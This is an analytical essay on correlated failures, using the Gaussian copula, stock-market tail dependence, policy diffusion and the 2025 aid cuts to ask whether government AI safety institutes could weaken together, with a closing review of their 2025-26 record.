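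Salmon (2009), in *Wired*'s *Recipe for Disaster*, blamed Li's formula for the collapse, saying people were making so much money from it that they largely ignored warnings about its limits. A reply in Scientific American, *The Real, and Simple, Equation That Killed Wall Street*, called this kind of story too simple. Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, defended mathematics against its critics while setting out the Gaussian copula's drawbacks. The origins of the crisis listed in slides on their paper include banks that made loans to sell them on, the rating agencies, and blindness to risk in the race to compete.

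The most detailed evidence comes from *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013), which is based largely on interviews with people in the market. The bank desks that used the formula on pools of corporate debt lost heavily, but not enough to destroy their banks. One interviewee spoke of losing a billion dollars, whereas it took roughly 20 to 50 billion to bring down a global bank. Losses on that scale came from CDOs built out of mortgage-backed securities, which cost Citigroup $34 billion and the insurer AIG $33 billion.

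Rating agencies had assessed those CDOs with simpler models from the same Gaussian family, and they had little data on how mortgage securities fail together. In 2001 Standard & Poor's set the correlation between securities backed by the same type of mortgage at 0.3, the figure it used for companies in the same industry. With a correlation that low, a CDO made from mediocre mortgage securities could have a very large top layer with the highest rating.

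In the five-institute example, using the wrong correlation can change the result more than using the wrong copula. If each institute has a 10% risk of failing and the correlation inside the Gaussian copula is 0.3, all five fail with probability 0.14%. Switching to the t copula with 4 degrees of freedom, with the correlation still at 0.3, raises that to about 0.35%. Keeping the Gaussian copula but raising the correlation to 0.8 gives 2.8%. This is a rough comparison, because the 0.8 is arbitrary and a smaller error in the correlation would have less effect.

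Many of the formula's users knew it had flaws. Of the five modellers who gave MacKenzie and Spears their view of it before the credit crisis, four were critical, and the fifth admitted that it tended to understate extreme events. The model allowed only one correlation for the whole pool, but to match market prices, users had to assume a higher correlation for the top layer than for the middle ones. They kept using it mainly because everyone else did. Traders' bonuses depended on recording the expected profit from a long deal on its first day, and accountants were much more willing to allow this if the valuation came from the standard model. Someone with a better model might also have lost money for years while market prices followed the standard one.

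On this evidence, bad inputs and incentives did more harm than the formula. But the formula made the error easier to make, because it reduced a judgment about whether American mortgages could all default together to a single moderate-looking number.

### Using the idea for a handful of institutions

The coefficient λ has no direct interpretation for a small group of AI safety institutes. It is a limit taken over increasingly extreme outcomes, and closure has no degrees. Losses of money or staff vary in size, but ten institutes with a few years of history provide no data on their worst 0.1% of outcomes.

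The usable quantity is the chance that the others fail, given that one has failed badly. An estimate has to specify the type of failure, the period, and how many of the others must fail. In both versions of the five-institute example, if one institute closes, each of the other four has a 35% chance of closing in the same year, so an average of 1.4 of them close. The two versions differ in the chance that all four close, which is 6.5% with the smoothly varying risk and 30% with the common shock. If the institutes were independent, it would be 0.01%.

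The chance that a second institute fails also depends on which one has failed already. Suppose a small institute has a 20% chance of losing most of its funding in a given year, a large one has a 5% chance, and there is a 4% chance that both do. The small institute then loses its funding in 80% of the years when the large one does (0.04/0.05), but the large one loses its funding in only 20% of the years when the small one does (0.04/0.20).

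## Do markets really move together more in crises?

Researchers can study joint disasters in stock markets because decades of weekly and monthly data include many crashes. Over weeks or months, national markets do fall together more than you would expect from their ordinary correlations. But part of the jump in correlation reported after a crash is a statistical artefact, and over several years, spreading money across countries has protected investors fairly well.

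### Falls and rises compared

Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, paired the American stock market with the British, French, German and Japanese ones, using monthly returns from 1959 to 1996. Over all 456 months, the correlation with the American market ranged from 0.52 for Britain to 0.27 for Japan. The two academics then estimated how closely the large falls went together, and separately how closely the large rises did. For the American and British markets they got these results:

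| Move away from the average month | Correlation in falls | Correlation in rises | What a normal distribution predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3% | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| More than 5% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| More than 8% | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| More than 10% | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The correlation between rises weakens as the moves get bigger, roughly as a normal distribution predicts, but the correlation between falls does not follow this pattern. Averaged over the four pairs, with a cut-off chosen separately for each market, the correlation was 0.51 for falls and 0.12 for rises. In Longin and Solnik's fitted model, these correspond to tail dependence of about 0.37 for falls and 0.09 for rises.

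These estimates are imprecise because they depend on only 16 to 25 very bad months per country. The gap between falls and rises was not statistically significant for Japan. But the estimates don't depend on a single event such as the crash of October 1987. The British market alone had 29 months with losses of more than 8%.

The gap is even bigger in later data. Page and Panariello (2018), in *When Diversification Fails*, sorted the months from 1970 to mid-2017 by how well American shares had done. The correlation between American shares and those of other developed countries was 0.87 in the worst 1% of months and -0.17 in the best 1%. Because 1% of that period is only about six months, they also gave some weight to less extreme months, which makes the figures steadier but still rough.

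They found the same pattern when they compared American shares with property, corporate bonds, emerging-market shares and seven types of hedge fund. Even "market-neutral" funds, which are designed not to depend on the market, had a much higher correlation with shares in crashes than in rallies. Both authors work for the asset manager T. Rowe Price, and they end by recommending more active risk management, the kind of service asset managers sell. Their advice therefore calls for some caution, but the basic pattern matches what Longin and Solnik had found.

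Mortgage-backed securities are especially relevant to institutions with short histories, because even decades of apparent independence from shares would have been poor evidence of how these securities would behave in late 2008, when it mattered most. An earlier study, which Page co-wrote using data up to February 2008, found that they were one of the few investments that seemed to move independently of shares in bad markets. In the last quarter of 2008, they fell along with nearly everything else.

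American government bonds are the main exception. They usually rise when shares crash, because frightened investors buy them. But when the trouble starts in bonds, shares can fall too, and in the 1970s and 1980s shares and bonds mostly moved together.

*Is the Potential for International Diversification Disappearing?* (Christoffersen, Errunza and colleagues, 2011) examines weekly returns in 16 developed markets from 1973 to 2009. The average correlation between the markets rose from about 0.3 in the mid-1970s to between 0.7 and 0.8 by the end of the period. If we treat the markets as equal in size and risk, the effective number of independent markets fell from about 2.9 to about 1.3. Tail dependence also increased, and it was stronger for falls than for gains.

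Among emerging markets, for which the data start only in 1989, tail dependence also rose but was still very low at the end of the period. Christoffersen and colleagues explain that these countries have frequent financial crises, but many are local. The comparison with developed markets is more reliable than the exact level of tail dependence. They estimated that level with a fitted model at the worst 0.1% of weeks, and the whole record for developed markets contains only about two such weeks. Emerging markets may also be becoming less separate. Their average correlation was above 0.5 by 2009, and it tended to be higher when a country had opened more of its market to foreign investors.

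### Why a big shock inflates the correlation

The main objection to much of this research is that a measured correlation rises automatically when markets become more volatile, even if the link between them hasn't changed. Suppose that market B always moves by half as much as market A, plus the effect of B's own local news. In ordinary times, A's typical move (its standard deviation) is 1%, and so is the effect of B's local news. The variance that B gets from A is then 0.5² = 0.25, and the variance from local news is 1, so A accounts for 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of B's variance. The correlation is the square root of that share, about 0.45.

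Now a crisis hits A, and its typical move triples to 3%. The variance that B gets from A rises to (0.5 × 3)² = 2.25, while the local part stays at 1. A now accounts for 69% of B's variance, and the correlation is 0.83. B still moves by half of any move in A, so the correlation rose only because A's moves grew relative to B's local news. A researcher who compared the two periods might mistake this for a closer link between the markets.

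Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, worked out how to remove this effect. If c is the correlation measured during the crisis and d is the proportional increase in the variance of the market where the crisis began, then:

corrected correlation = c / √(1 + d(1 − c²))

In the example, A's variance rises from 1 to 9, so d is 8, and the correction turns 0.83 back into 0.45. Forbes and Rigobon, both then at MIT, applied this to three crises. They defined contagion as a statistically significant rise in correlation after a shock to one market, and counted the markets that met the definition before and after the correction:

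| Crisis | Other markets tested | Contagion before correction | Contagion after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| American crash, 1987 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Mexican currency crisis, 1994 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| Hong Kong crash, 1997 | 27 | 15 | 1 |

Italy was the one remaining case. Forbes and Rigobon varied the dates, the data frequency and the source of the crisis, and contagion almost always disappeared. The published version, Forbes and Rigobon (2002), again reports "virtually no increase" in correlation after the adjustment.

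These tests could easily have missed a real change, however, because the crisis periods were short. The one for Mexico lasted less than two weeks. The corrected correlation between Mexico and Argentina was 0.50 in that period, compared with 0.40 overall, but its standard error was 0.31, so the true figure could have been almost anything between zero and one. Even after correction, the average correlation with Hong Kong rose from 0.22 before the 1997 crisis to 0.32 during it.

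The correction also assumes that influence runs from A to B only and that no unmeasured shock hits both markets at once. Forbes and Rigobon acknowledge these assumptions, though their preliminary checks suggested that violating them made little difference. The second assumption is a problem for anyone studying common shocks, because it rules out the unmeasured ones.

Even if they are entirely right, I think their result is less comforting than it sounds for anyone relying on diversification.

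In the example, a 10% fall in A takes about 5% off B even though the link between them never changes. The correction tests only whether the link tightened during the crisis, and an unchanged link can pass on large losses when the first shock is large. The same could be true of governments. If a policy change in one country normally shifts policy in the others a little, an unusually large change could damage several institutes at once, even though governments influence each other no more than before.

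Longin and Solnik knew about the volatility problem and designed their study to avoid it. They point out that if two markets have a constant correlation of 0.5, the correlation will be 0.21 in the calmer half of months and 0.62 in the more volatile half. Sorting by volatility mixes large rises with large falls, which inflates the second figure. They therefore measured the correlation separately for falls and rises, and compared each with what a normal distribution with a constant correlation would produce at the same cut-off. That benchmark gets lower as the cut-off gets more extreme. With an overall correlation of 0.8, it is 0.48 for moves of more than one standard deviation and 0.14 for moves of more than four. The observed correlation in falls tended to go up instead. Volatility alone would also affect rises and falls equally, so it can't explain why their correlations differ.

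A normal distribution may be the wrong benchmark, though. *Increasing correlations or just fat tails?* (Campbell-Pownall, Forbes and colleagues, 2008) replaced it with a Student t distribution, which makes extreme returns more common, and found significantly less support for a rise in correlation. But a t distribution already has tail dependence, so the disagreement is mostly about how to describe joint crashes. The t distribution also treats rises and falls alike, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

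In 2021, Page and three co-authors, all from the investment industry, raised a different problem. Some earlier studies measured correlation only in periods when both investments did badly, according to a review published by CAIA, an association for investment professionals. That leaves out the periods when one investment's gains offset the other's losses, which is when diversification works. Page and Panariello had avoided this by sorting on American shares alone, and Longin and Solnik's model also takes account of months when only one market crossed the cut-off. After fixing the problem, the four still found that in most cases correlations shift in the wrong direction for investors, according to *Is Diversification a Myth?*, a summary from State Street, which employs two of them.

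### What changes over longer periods

A separate objection accepts that markets crash together but denies that this matters much to a patient investor. Asness, Israelov and Liew (2011), in *International Diversification Works (Eventually)*, compared two portfolios for investors in each of 22 countries between 1950 and 2008. One held only shares from the investor's own country, and the other held equal amounts of all the countries' markets for which there were data. These are the average results after inflation:

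| | Worst month | Worst five years |
|---|---|---|
| Home market | -27% | -57% |
| Global portfolio during the home market's worst period | -17% | -16% |
| Global portfolio during its own worst period | -23% | -39% |

The worst one-month loss was only slightly smaller for the global portfolio than for the home market. In October 1987, an American investor would have lost 21% with either. Over five years the difference was much larger. During the home market's worst five years, the global portfolio lost less than a third as much.

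To explain this, Asness and colleagues split returns into changes in valuation (the price investors will pay for a given stream of dividends) and economic performance (the dividends themselves and their growth). Over three months, changes in valuation accounted for 96% of the variation in returns, and more than half of that came from changes shared by all the countries, which fits the idea that investors panic everywhere at once. Economic performance specific to one country explained only 1% of the variation over three months, but 39% over 15 years. The clearest case is Japan, where shares lost 40% after inflation in the 1990s, while the global portfolio gained 131% for a Japanese investor.

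All three authors work for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm. The long-run evidence is thinner than the number of countries suggests, because the whole period contains fewer than 12 separate five-year spells and many countries' data start after 1950. The benefit also depends on spreading the money evenly across countries. When Asness and colleagues weighted countries by stock market size, which put about half the money in the United States, the global portfolio's advantage in the worst cases grew little or not at all over longer periods. A network of AI safety institutes that depends heavily on Britain would have a similar weakness.

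The result is also hard to apply to institutions. All 22 markets were still open in 2008, so the data include none that closed for good. An institute that has lost its staff has to be rebuilt, whereas a share index that has lost 57% can recover without that. And if a dangerous model appeared while most institutes were closed, it would help little that their fortunes were likely to diverge over the following decade.

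The two papers from investment firms are compatible despite their opposite-sounding titles, because Page and Panariello studied returns over months, while Asness and colleagues studied periods of up to 15 years. For AI safety institutions, the question is whether a political shock is more like a panic, which hits every country and passes, or Japan's lost decade, which hit one country and lasted. A shock that hit every country and lasted would be worse than either.

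### Three causes of joint falls

Markets can fall together because an outside shock hits them all, because trouble spreads from one to another, or because the same investors hold assets in several of them and have to sell. All three produce a high correlation, but each has a different political counterpart.

A rise in world interest rates is one shared factor, since it can slow growth in many countries at once. Bua and Trecroci (2017), in *International Equity Markets Interdependence*, found that long spells of high volatility always coincided with economic slowdowns, which suggests that shared factors matter a good deal. The political counterpart is a change in mood or circumstances that affects many governments at the same time, such as a general turn against regulation. The common shock in the five-institute example was a change of this kind.

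Trouble can also spread from one country to another. If one country devalues its currency, its exports become cheaper and its competitors lose sales. A crisis in one country may also lead investors to reassess similar countries. Bekaert, Ehrmann and colleagues (2014), in *The Global Crisis and Equity Market Contagion*, tested for such effects in the crisis of 2007 to 2009, using 415 portfolios, each holding one industry's shares in one of 55 countries. They estimated how strongly each portfolio normally responded to the American market, to global finance and to its home market. They counted only movement beyond what those responses predicted as contagion, which avoids the volatility problem.

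Bekaert and colleagues found little contagion from the United States and global finance. The larger change was inside countries, where the portfolios' response to their home market rose by an average of 50%. Contagion was worse in countries with high political risk, high unemployment or large deficits, and government guarantees for bank debt and deposits reduced it. Countries with closer financial ties to the rest of the world experienced less contagion from the United States. The researchers interpret this as a "wake-up call", in which the crisis led investors to pay more attention to each country's own weaknesses.

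Forbes and Rigobon describe a political explanation by the economist Allan Drazen for the European devaluations of 1993. Political pressure may keep a central bank committed to a fixed exchange rate, but once one country gives up, others can follow with less political damage, so devaluations cluster. Closures of AI safety institutes could cluster in the same way if the first government to close one takes most of the criticism. A closure could also act as a wake-up call, prompting other governments to ask what their own institutes were achieving. Institutes with few results or few allies would then be most at risk.

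Forced selling starts with investors who have borrowed money to buy shares. When the shares fall, the lender demands cash, and the investors may have to raise it by selling other assets, including shares in countries where nothing has gone wrong, which pushes prices down there too. Government AI safety institutes have no close equivalent, because no outside investor owns a stake in several of them. Nonprofits that share a donor face a similar risk, because a foundation that runs short of money may cut their grants however well they are doing.

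## Why would governments turn against the same kind of institution at the same time?

Governments might weaken their AI safety institutes at the same time because one event hit them all, because they copied each other, or because a powerful state put pressure on them. The closures and budget cuts could look much the same in each case, but the amount of warning would differ. A shared budget crisis could reach every institute in the same year. Imitation takes longer because the other governments have to notice what the first one did. A government's response to pressure would depend on how badly it needs the state applying it.

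Foreign aid in 2025 is the best-measured recent case of many governments cutting the same thing at the same time. It partly supports the worry about common shocks. Most donors cut aid, but the United States alone accounted for three-quarters of the fall.

### Common causes and imitation

A common cause can turn several governments against the same kind of institution even if they pay no attention to each other and have no opinion about AI safety. A recession lowers tax revenue in many countries, and their finance ministries all look for savings. A war leads several governments to move money into defence. Or voters in several countries, annoyed by the same rise in prices, elect parties that also dislike regulators.

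Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for imitation among governments, meaning that one government's decisions systematically depend on what other governments have already done. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) describe four mechanisms. Learning, emulation and competition are forms of imitation, and coercion is a form of pressure.

Learning means that a government changes its beliefs after seeing how a policy worked elsewhere. If Britain closed its institute and two quiet years followed, Canadian ministers might decide they didn't need theirs. This would be poor reasoning, because an institute exists to catch rare dangers. If closing it created a 2% yearly risk of disaster (an invented figure), there would still be a 96% chance of two quiet years, so Canada would have learned almost nothing from them.

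Governments do learn selectively. Chang Kil Lee and David Strang studied public-sector downsizing in OECD countries in the 1980s and 1990s. According to a summary by Simmons and colleagues, they found that governments responded strongly to evidence that a smaller public sector helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that a larger one did. Lee and Strang attribute this to an influential group of experts who had already defined downsizing as the solution. This is the case in the collection closest to AI safety institutes, because it concerns governments shrinking their own organisations.

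Emulation requires even less evidence. A government copies countries it regards as peers, or adopts whatever experts currently treat as normal. Developing countries, for example, ratified labour treaties guaranteeing welfare rights that they couldn't afford to provide. Emulation may partly explain why AI safety institutes spread so rapidly after Britain founded the first one. Institutes that governments founded because others had them could be vulnerable when the fashion changes.

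Governments compete for investment and exports. Developing countries, for example, were much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors when their main rivals had done so. A government might fear that strict rules would send AI companies to its neighbours. That fear is a stronger reason to weaken the EU's AI Office, which can sanction developers, than to close an institute that only gives advice and costs companies little.

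### Telling a shared shock from imitation

A shock that hits several countries at once produces the same cluster of decisions as imitation would, so it is easy to see imitation where there is none. Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2014), in *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves*, criticised research on democratisation for this mistake. Dictatorships often give way to democracies in waves, as in Eastern Europe around 1990, and most researchers had attributed the waves to diffusion between countries. But many had tested only whether countries with democratic neighbours were more likely to democratise, regardless of when the neighbours had done so. In such a test, Mexico's transition in 2000 counts as evidence for diffusion because Mexico borders the United States. Yet the United States had become a democracy some two centuries earlier, so its example can't explain why later transitions happened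 close together.

Houle and colleagues proposed a two-step process and tested it on 125 autocracies between 1875 and 2004. They found that economic crises, which tend to strike similar countries together, brought dictatorships down, and that the presence of democracies abroad then affected whether a democracy or another dictatorship took over. Political turmoil can also cause economic crises, so they checked the result using changes in growth caused by rainfall, which politics can't influence.

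The published version, *Diffusion or Confusion?* (2016), adds international political shocks to the economic ones. *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) gives such shocks even more weight, finding that abrupt shifts in power among leading states shaped the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism, independently of diffusion between countries. Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward, however, gave diffusion a larger role in the timing. They found in 2006 that a transition in a neighbouring country made one at home more likely in the same year.

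AI safety institutes could fail in two steps as well. A budget crisis or a new government would put an institute under review, and ministers would then look at what other countries had done with theirs. The common shock would determine how many institutes come under review at once, and imitation would influence how many survive. But a closure abroad could also help an institute survive, because its supporters could learn from it. Houle and colleagues point out that dictators who survived the Arab Spring did the same, studying the mistakes of those who fell.

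Simmons and colleagues suggest tests for each of their mechanisms. Adding the common cause gives a rough guide to what we should expect to see:

| Route | Governments most likely to cut | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Those most exposed to the shock | Soon after the shock, in no particular order |
| Learning | Those that have seen an earlier cut apparently succeed | After the results are known |
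| Emulation | Those that regard the first mover as a peer | After the first mover |
| Competition | Rivals for the same investment or exports | After a rival gains an advantage |
| Pressure | Those most dependent on the powerful state | After the demand |

### Pressure from a powerful state

Pressure can take the form of threats or conditions attached to money. It can also be softer, as when a large country sets a standard that smaller ones would lose too much by ignoring. Simmons and colleagues argue that to show pressure caused a change, a researcher has to identify the powerful actor, establish that it wanted the change, and trace how it influenced the others.

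A draft letter from the US State Department shows how one government might press dozens of others at once. Pax Silica is an American initiative, launched in 2025, to secure supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals. In the draft, which Reuters described in an August 2026 article carried by The Jerusalem Post, the department warned the 35 signatories of a related American statement on AI that membership of Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated, and Reuters couldn't establish when the department meant to send it or whether the text might change.

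The draft never mentions China, but its obvious target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in July with 29 founding members. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that the draft's wording is broad enough to cover joint projects unrelated to China. It also lists ways Washington could pressure countries that build AI capacity together, including licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, and the use of security relationships.

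None of the reported text concerns AI safety institutes, and the United States belongs to their international network, so it has no obvious reason to treat the network as a rival. But Japan, South Korea, Australia and the EU are members of both the network and Pax Silica. If the United States decided that some kind of testing conflicted with its interests, it could make the same demand of all four at once.

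Whether they would comply is much less clear. Kazakhstan joined both the American and the Chinese initiatives and was still a member of both in late October 2026, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. It depends heavily on American technology. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. If even a country this dependent hadn't chosen a side, the pressure was perhaps not very strong, although Kazakhstan may never have received the letter.

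A State Department cable from February 2026 is another sign of this approach. According to Reuters' *America orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives*, it told American diplomats to lobby against foreign laws on how technology companies handle personal data. The draft and the cable are good evidence of what American officials wanted, but they don't show that any government changed course as a result.

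### What happened to foreign aid in 2025

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, collects aid figures from the 34 members of its Development Assistance Committee (33 countries and the EU institutions). According to its *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), the members' aid fell by 23.1% after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, to $174.3 billion. This was the largest annual fall on record. Twenty-six members cut their aid, and the five largest donors all made cuts in the same year for the first time.

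The table shows how much each of the five contributed. The percentage points are approximate, calculated from the OECD's figures.

| Donor | Aid in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Points of the 23.1% fall | What shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $29.0 billion | -56.9% | 17.3 | The whole programme |
| Germany | $29.1 billion | -17.4% | 2.7 | The whole programme, especially humanitarian aid and refugee costs |
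| Britain | $17.2 billion | -10.8% | 0.9 | Mainly direct aid to other countries, including humanitarian aid, and refugee costs |
| France | $14.5 billion | -10.9% | 0.8 | Mainly money for international organisations |
| Japan | $16.2 billion | -5.6% | 0.4 | Mainly grants through international organisations |
| The other 28 countries | $68.3 billion | about -3% | 1.0 | Varied |

The last column shows which parts of each budget fell, but not the reasons governments gave. The American reason was openly ideological. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 froze foreign aid on the grounds that much of it conflicted with American interests and values, and the administration then dismantled USAID, the main aid agency. Germany's new coalition said it needed a lower aid target to bring its budget under control. France was also trying to reduce its deficit. In 2021 it passed a law setting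 a target for aid of 0.7% of national income by 2025, but it reached only 0.42%, and its 2026 budget cuts another €803 million, according to Focus 2030's *Historic drop in Official Development Assistance in 2025* (2026).

In February 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that Britain would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for higher military spending. Most of that cut had not yet happened in 2025, so it probably explains little of the 10.8% fall. Japan's fall might be ordinary variation. The OECD attributes New Zealand's larger fall of 12.8% partly to the timing of payments within a three-year budget.

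In *Rising Military Spending in the Context of Falling Development Assistance*, a study for the peace research institute SIPRI, Liang and Tian (2026) found that many donors cited military needs to justify cutting aid. But the savings were small compared with the planned increases in military spending, including in Germany and Britain. Defence may therefore have been a convenient justification as well as a cause, since governments could have found most of the extra money without cutting aid.

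Eight countries raised their aid or held it steady. Hungary's rose by 45.7%, Spain's by 10.7%, Sweden's by 9.6%, Luxembourg's by 8.9%, Iceland's by 3.6%, Denmark's by 3.0% and Norway's by 1.7%, while Italy's hardly changed. Spain's increase came partly from spending on refugees at home, and Sweden's followed a 13.4% cut the year before. Still, the Nordic countries have at least as much reason as Britain to worry about Russia, and the OECD lists four of them as raising aid in a year when other countries cited defence as a reason to cut it.

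### How unusual was it for so many donors to cut?

The number of donors cutting aid was not much higher in 2025, the year of the record fall, than in 2024, when aid fell by only 6.1%. In 2025, 26 of the committee's 34 members made cuts. In 2024, 22 of its then 32 members did, according to Focus 2030's *Historic drop in Official Development Assistance in 2024* (2025). If each of the 34 members in 2025 had independently had the same 69% chance of cutting, we would expect about 23 cuts, give or take three, so the 26 cuts alone are not strong evidence of a coordinated retreat.

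One earlier year provides only a weak base rate, and 2024 was unusual because it ended five years of growth. A common shock may well have started then. The comparison mainly shows that counting cuts is a poor way to measure what changed in 2025.

The first joint cut by the five largest donors is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose each donor cuts aid in four years out of ten, independently of the others. (The figure is invented, but small cuts are common in most budgets.) All five would then cut together in about 1% of years, which gives a roughly even chance of at least one joint cut since the OECD's records began in 1960. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the size of the cuts, since four of the five exceeded 10%.

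Earlier crises would also have been a misleading guide to when aid would fall. Aid fell by 23.1% in a year when GDP grew by 1.7%, but it had grown by 4.0% in 2020, when GDP fell by 4.1% in the pandemic, and by 16.8% in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2023, one could reasonably have concluded that donors respond to a common shock by giving more. Anyone who did would have been surprised by the later fall, as investors in mortgage-backed securities were surprised in 2008.

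### One large donor or many donors together?

A total can collapse because its parts fall together (correlation) or because one very large part falls (concentration). In 2024, the United States provided about 30% of the committee's aid. Its 57% cut alone took about 17 percentage points off the total, and cuts by all the other countries account for the remaining 6.

Even with no correlation, the 33 countries would have provided only as much diversification as about seven donors of equal size, assuming their budgets were equally volatile. Anyone who looked only at the total might have mistaken a mostly American decision for a worldwide turn against aid.

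Countries also moved together to some extent. Aid from countries other than the United States fell by about 8%, and the median country cut its aid by 6.3%. But much of this may have happened because fewer refugees arrived, not because governments turned against aid. Aid statistics include the cost of hosting refugees at home during their first year. That cost peaked in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and fell by about $6.5 billion in 2025. If none of those savings were American, they could explain up to half of the drop outside the United States.

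The number of other donors that failed badly alongside the United States in 2025 depends on the threshold. No other country lost more than half of its budget that year, but three others out of 32 (Czechia, Ireland and Belgium) lost more than a fifth. The OECD attributes the Czech and Irish falls particularly to lower refugee costs.

But a one-year measure misses slower declines. Agence Europe's *More than half of EU countries reduced their international aid budgets* reports that Germany had already cut its aid by 17.2% in 2024. After another cut in 2025, its aid had fallen by nearly a third in two years, though by less than a fifth in each. The OECD expects total aid to fall by a further 5.8% in 2026.

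### Did other donors fill the gap?

If other countries had given more because the United States gave less, their aid would have been negatively correlated with American aid, which is the relationship we would want among institutions in a network. This happened in Ukraine. American aid to the country fell by 91%, or $8.7 billion, but 23 countries increased theirs and the EU institutions sent 65% more than in 2024. Total aid to Ukraine rose by 18.7% to $44.9 billion, the most that any country has ever received in a year. These figures make the other donors look slightly more generous than they were, because $20.4 billion of the EU money was part of a loan scheme led by the G7.

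The committee's direct aid fell by 26.3% to sub-Saharan Africa and by 25.8% to the world's least developed countries. Donors outside the committee offset little of the overall fall. Twelve of them gave 4.5% more than in 2024, with large increases from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, but this added only roughly $0.6 billion, while aid from the committee's members fell by about $50 billion. Germany cut its own aid by more than a sixth but still became the world's largest donor for the first time, narrowly ahead of the United States. *Development aid plummets in 2025 amid USAID gutting* (Hallam, 2026) quotes a German security expert who thought that cutting aid after the American withdrawal was against Germany's own interests.

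European governments replaced American money on a large scale where their own security was at stake. If an AI safety institute closed, governments elsewhere might expand their own institutes for the same reason, but only if they believed the closed institute's work had been protecting them too.

### Which route does the aid case support?

For the donors other than the United States, the evidence best fits a common cause. Carsten Staur, who chairs the OECD committee, described them as facing "budgetary, security-related or political pressures".

 

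The timing also fits, because by the time Trump returned to office, twenty-two members had already cut their aid in 2024 and governments had set most of their 2025 budgets.

Imitation is harder to rule out for the cuts still to come. Starmer's announcement came about five weeks after the American freeze, and it is easier to cut aid when the largest donor has just cut much more. Stated reasons wouldn't reveal imitation, because governments rarely admit to copying each other. A better test would be whether the countries that cut most in 2026 and 2027 have the closest ties to Washington or the largest deficits and military commitments.

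The United States pressed its NATO allies to spend more on defence, and several of them then gave defence as their reason for spending less on aid. There is little sign that the United States pressed other donors to cut aid itself. Pressure over one policy can therefore affect another that it was not aimed at.

### How much does an aid budget resemble an AI safety institute?

Aid budgets are far larger than those of AI safety institutes. Britain's aid budget in 2025 was more than a hundred times the funding reported for its AI institute in 2024. A finance minister who needs billions for defence can take some of the money from aid, but would save little by closing the institute. Fiscal strain, which seems to have driven many of the aid cuts, should therefore threaten institutes less.

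Being small has disadvantages too. When Germany cut its aid, Oxfam and the large church charities protested publicly. A technical institute has few organised supporters, and most voters have never heard of it, so a minister could close it at little political risk. Aid is also easier to cut partially. A ministry can cut a tenth from hundreds of projects and keep most of them running, whereas an institute that loses its few specialists in biological weapons can no longer test for them.

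Spending figures would also not show when an institute's mandate changed or it lost independence, so several institutes could weaken together while their combined funding stayed the same.

The same shock might even push aid agencies and AI safety institutes in opposite directions. War and rivalry between great powers gave governments a reason to take money from aid, but an institute that tests AI models for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons can present itself as part of national defence. It might then gain money and staff where aid agencies lost them, but do less work on risks that defence ministries care little about.

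## Did government AI safety institutes weaken together in 2025 and 2026?

AI safety institutes do not seem to have weakened together the way aid budgets did, though there is good evidence for only a few. Within about ten months in 2025, the British and American institutes and their international network all dropped the word "safety" from their names. But only the American institute has a documented loss of capacity, and it lost independence rather than money. Meanwhile, Germany decided to found its own institute.

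### The record by country

The table covers the network's ten members and Germany from January 2025 to early December 2026. "Unknown" marks a record that still needs checking and does not mean the institute was stable.

| Institute | Closed | Budget cut | Mandate changed | Independence lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No, flat at $10 million a year | Yes, towards security and competitiveness | Yes |
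| Britain | No | None known | Slightly | None known |
| France, European Union | No, as of August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Kenya | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Germany (new in 2026) | No | Too new | Too new | Too new |

The two members with a detailed record, Britain and the United States, are atypical. Britain has the largest institute, and most leading AI companies are American, so journalists watch these two institutes far more closely than Kenya's. A small institute could lose half its staff without any foreign newspaper reporting it. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany's new institute was already in contact with the French and EU bodies in August 2026, so both were at least open then.

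The table leaves out loss of model access, which depends more on American companies and officials than on an institute's own government.

### Did the work change along with the names?

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June, the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December the network took its present name.

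These three changes are not fully independent pieces of evidence. The network's old name called its members AI safety institutes, and it no longer fit once the two best-known members had dropped "safety" from their own names. The first two changes may also be connected. Britain renamed its institute less than a month after President Trump returned to office, so ministers may have chosen a name they expected the new administration to like. Or both governments may have been part of the wider retreat from "safety" that Kraus saw in joint statements.

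In Britain, the work seems to have changed only a little. When ministers announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but its earlier tests had mostly covered other subjects, such as biological and cyber risks and developers' safeguards. The institute's listed research areas still include alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and control, which means preventing harm from systems that might not. Researchers consider both central to AI safety, and neither would be an obvious priority for an ordinary security agency.

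The American change went further. According to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026), the revised mission gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. The institute's public work fits that description. It compared leading Chinese models with American ones and reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a letter, Republican Senator Ted Budd praised this research for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

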